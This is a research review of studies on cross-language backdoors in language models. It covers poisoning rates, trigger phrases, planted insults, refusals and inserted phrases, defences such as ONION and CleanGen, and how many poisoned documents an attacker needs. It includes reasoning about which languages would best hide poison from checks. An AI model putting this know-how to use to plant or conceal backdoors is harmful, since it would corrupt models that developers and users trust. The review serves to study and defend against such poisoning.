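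Finally, they tested only models with a separate encoder and decoder. Most large language models have just a decoder, which handles both the input and the output. Wang and colleagues left these out because they were expensive to train and, at the time, worse at translating between many languages, especially low-resource ones.

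## Do backdoors also cross languages in large language models?

Wang and colleagues left out large language models in 2024 because the models translated poorly. That is no longer a good reason, since the best models Han and colleagues tested in 2026 did only moderately worse in low-resource languages than in larger languages. A backdoor in such a model could now affect translations too.

Nobody seems to have repeated the translation experiment on a large language model. Researchers have instead planted other behaviours, such as refusing a request, and checked whether they appear in languages whose training data they had not altered. These tests can show whether a backdoor crosses between languages, but not how often a planted mistranslation would do so.

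### A trigger that survives translation

*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), written by the same five people as the other 2024 paper and two more, reports the most extensive tests. The researchers poisoned instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns from examples to answer requests. They used 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages and altered 1,000 of those in one language, or 20% of that language's data and 1.7% of the total. They ended each altered request with a trigger, the sentence "I like this topic" in that language, and changed the answer to an insult, a refusal, or a reply that opened with the name of a defunct airline. To test the other languages, they translated the trigger.

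Their main model was the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The insult appeared more than 99% of the time in whichever language they had poisoned, but it spread unevenly to others. It spread most when they poisoned Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese, with rates above 50% in some other languages.

Poisoning two languages at once worked better. With Portuguese and Vietnamese, the average over all 12 languages was 71.3%. That average includes the two poisoned languages, and without them it would be about 66%. It also hides a sharp split, which is easiest to see in the results for another pair, Spanish and Indonesian:

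| Unpoisoned language | Insult | Airline name |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 2.0% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 1.7% |

BLOOM was not pretrained on the bottom five languages, and He and colleagues think this is why the backdoor rarely transferred to them. Language family seems to have mattered less, since the backdoor transferred to Chinese and Vietnamese but not to German.

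The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o were higher still. The model refused triggered requests an average of 99.5% of the time across the 12 languages after fine-tuning on poisoned French, and 99.7% after fine-tuning on poisoned Chinese. But the attack was easier because He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only one language. Poisoned examples therefore made up 20% of the data instead of 1.7%, and there were no clean examples in other languages to counteract them.

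Refusing is also an easy behaviour to spread, because GPT-4o can already refuse in many languages and the backdoor only has to trigger a refusal. A planted mistranslation is harder because the model has to learn it from the poisoned data. The airline name is closer to a toxin, since it is an unwanted phrase in an otherwise normal answer. When the French data was poisoned, the name appeared in at least 89% of GPT-4o's answers in every other language tested.

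The paper's abstract also reports an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages. In that test, the request and its trigger were in the poisoned language (French or Chinese), and only the answer was in another language. The test shows that the refusal crosses between languages, but not that the trigger does.

### Shared spelling or shared meaning?

The backdoors in the translation experiment seemed to depend on how the trigger was spelled. Spelling can't explain the results in *TUBA*, because the French and Chinese translations of "I like this topic" have no characters in common.

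When He and colleagues used requests about Barack Obama as the trigger and poisoned only the French training data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused them almost every time, even in languages with other scripts. The Tamil-script triggers in the translation experiment did not transfer as widely. Rewording the trigger sentence left GPT-4o's refusal rate above 95%. The topic of sport also worked as a trigger, without any fixed wording.

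The backdoor still transfers better when the trigger is spelled the same in every language. Using the English sentence as the trigger throughout raised the attack's average success rate on BLOOM above 95% for insults, refusals in English and the airline name, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers. But when the model was supposed to refuse in the user's own language, it did so only 10% of the time with the English trigger. Most of the refusals were in Spanish or Indonesian, the poisoned languages.

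He and colleagues also plotted BLOOM's internal representations of requests containing the trigger. In languages they had not poisoned, requests that set off the backdoor lay closer to the poisoned-language requests than requests that failed to set it off. This fits the idea that the backdoor spreads through representations the languages share, although the plot can't show what caused the spread.

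In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested causes more directly. They studied three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers copied the activity of one attention head (a component that passes information between words) from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the switch became. They repeated this for every head to rank them, and made a similar ranking for ordinary French and German text without a trigger.

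The two rankings shared between three and six of their top ten heads, when almost none would overlap by chance. Disabling the shared heads clearly disrupted German but had little effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models, which saw a lot of it in training.

These backdoors therefore rely partly on components that the model already uses for language. The planted behaviour was itself a change of language, which makes this reuse less surprising. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in one language works in another, and it leaves open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

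### Models where little or nothing crossed

Backdoors transferred much less in other experiments. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in six languages. They poisoned 600, 800 or 1,000 of the 24,000 training examples, all in one language, by adding a trigger word and changing the rating. The trigger was usually the same string in every language, so shared spelling could explain any transfer.

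Even so, the results depended heavily on the model. With the trigger "cf", poisoned English examples had almost no effect on other languages in Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. In Llama 3.1, 800 of them produced rates of 45% in German and 36% in Portuguese, but only 3% in Hindi. Gemma-7B gave the most extreme results:

| Poisoned examples | English poisoned: rates in the other five languages | Hindi poisoned: rates in the other five languages |
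|---|---|---|
| 600 | 92–100% | 0.4–2.0% |
| 800 | 83–100% | 0.4–1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8–2.4% | 0–8% |

Poison in English spread to almost every other language, while poison in Hindi hardly spread. But the effect of the English poison vanished when the number of poisoned examples rose from 800 to 1,000, and Beniwal and colleagues don't explain why. They tried several training settings, so the drop may have more to do with how they trained that model than with the amount of poison.

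Some of their high rates come from broken models. A model that gives most sentences the same rating can look as if it has a very successful backdoor. With the trigger "schuhe" and 1,000 poisoned Italian examples, Gemma gave the attacker's rating to 74–82% of triggered sentences in all six languages, but its accuracy on clean sentences was 24–29%, about what it would get by guessing among the four ratings.

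They also report results for "cf" written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and conclude that the script made little difference. But Gemma's figures for the two scripts are identical in every language except Hindi. The most likely explanation is that the Devanagari version appeared only in the Hindi sentences. If so, 600 poisoned English examples affected 92% of Hindi sentences when the trigger was in Latin letters and under 1% when it was in Devanagari. That would fit the shared-spelling explanation very well, but it relies on a guess about how they ran the test.

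Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce *TUBA* on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found no transfer, with a success rate of 0% in all 24 tests on languages they had not poisoned. They used 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French, and altered 200 answers in either English or Chinese to include "at McDonald's" or its Chinese equivalent. They tried both inserting the phrase at random and having GPT-5.1 work it in naturally.

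This is weak evidence against transfer because the attack barely worked. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, poisoned English examples made the phrase appear in at most 1% of English answers, so there was almost no effect to transfer. Chinese poisoning worked better within Chinese, so the 12 tests that started from Chinese are more informative.

The setup also differed from the original. Li and colleagues altered only 200 examples, while He and colleagues altered 1,000 or 2,000 in most of their tests, although 500 were enough for average rates above 40% across the 12 languages for insults and refusals. Li and colleagues also don't mention a trigger sentence. If there was none, the model had no cue for when to use the phrase, and even a model that matched the training data perfectly would use it in only about 10% of its answers in the poisoned language.

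Li and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how well a model handles many languages, and that the models they tested were too weak. Earlier work by He and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM, whose average rate for refusals in the user's language nearly doubled between its smallest version and the 7.1-billion-parameter one. But the smallest version, with only 560 million parameters, still averaged roughly 30%. The two poisoned languages can account for at most 17 percentage points of that, so some transfer happened in a model smaller than any that Li and colleagues tested.

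*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* also found a behaviour crossing languages in a fairly small model. A multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmful English text, misbehaved to varying degrees in all eight languages tested, including Hausa and Yoruba. This was general misbehaviour without a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors. Still, it makes small size a poor explanation on its own for the 0% result, and the weak attack is at least as likely a cause.

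### Defences for language models

He and colleagues tried four defences on BLOOM after poisoning Spanish and Indonesian. Without any defence, the insult appeared in 61.6% of answers on average across the 12 languages.

- **ONION** deletes words from the request that a language model finds out of place. It lowered the average to 51.9%.
- **Clean fine-tuning** trains the model further on unpoisoned examples, here 500 in each language. It lowered the average to 53.9%.
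- **BEEAR** looks for the shift that a backdoor causes in the model's internal representations and trains the model to resist it. It lowered the average to 54.7%.
- **CleanGen** compares the model's choice of words with that of a clean reference model and replaces the suspicious ones. It lowered the average to zero.

ONION's results partly support the argument that defences built on language models fail outside the largest languages. ONION cut the insult rate from 99% to 51% in French and from 95% to 74% in English, but barely changed it in Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian or Vietnamese. But on GPT-4o it roughly halved the refusal rate in Japanese too, so language size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

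CleanGen's obvious weakness is that it needs a clean reference model. A developer might have a trustworthy model that is older or less capable, so He et al. are too pessimistic when they argue that a developer who already had a clean model would have little reason to train on untrusted data. They didn't test whether an older or weaker model would work, since their reference was another BLOOM model trained on the same kind of data without the poison.

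They did test a reference model with a different backdoor. The insults still disappeared, but the reference model's own backdoor, a refusal in English, appeared in 55–61% of answers. For translation, a developer could use the same comparison to flag disagreements between the models instead of replacing words automatically. Two models from different sources are unlikely to share a planted mistranslation unless both learned it from the same web pages.

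Tools that trace a model's workings have helped less so far. Beniwal and colleagues used one to follow information through Gemma and found that the main paths bypassed the trigger word, even when the backdoor worked. Lasnier and colleagues think developers could monitor the components a backdoor is likely to take over, but warn that disabling those components could damage the model's normal abilities.

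### Can the poison start in a small language?

None of these studies tested the transfer that worried Wang and colleagues, from a low-resource language to a high-resource one. Beniwal and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and He and colleagues all gave every language the same number of instruction examples, so they did not reproduce the large data imbalance between the poisoned pair and the target pair in the translation experiment.

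The poisoned languages were not low-resource either. Thai comes closest, because GPT-3.5 appears to have learned it poorly. When He and colleagues poisoned Thai, GPT-3.5 refused almost only in Thai, with an average refusal rate of 3.7% in the other languages. The same attack on GPT-4o reached 95.0%.

This suggests a problem for the attacker, because the languages that developers are least able to check are often the ones that models handle worst, and a backdoor planted in such a language may not spread to others. If so, small languages would become more useful to attackers as models get better at them. But Thai is only one language, and it has far more text than most. The Hindi results don't settle the matter, since a backdoor planted in Hindi did spread to German in Llama 3.1, where 800 examples with the trigger "cf" produced a rate of 36%.

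The stage of training matters too. The audits that found so much bad text in small languages looked at web data, which developers use for pretraining. Instruction data is much smaller, and He and colleagues assume an attacker would poison it by contributing to a shared annotation project. A developer can read 60,000 instruction examples far more easily than a web crawl.

The best evidence on how much poison an attacker needs in pretraining comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a rare string preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the string, but with 100, none did so reliably. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much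 clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter more than their share of the data. This would help explain why the percentages in cross-language studies differ so much. The 1,000 poisoned examples that He and colleagues put into one language were 1.7% of their data, while the 1,024 or 8,192 altered sentence pairs in the translation experiment were less than 0.01%.

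If a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents, very small languages would be harder for an attacker to use. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which is probably between one and two megabytes of text. Many languages have less than five megabytes of public text, so this much poison would be a large share of what a developer could collect. An attacker would do better with a language that has enough text to hide the documents but few people checking it. Shorter documents might work as well, which would weaken this objection.

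The figure of 250 may also be too low for mistranslations. The trigger was a string with almost no normal uses, so it had few of the correct examples that help protect common words from poisoning. Anthropic, an AI company that worked on the study with two British institutes, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Souly and colleagues planted one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Its success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. But the trigger appeared in English text in both training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether a backdoor planted in one language would work in another.
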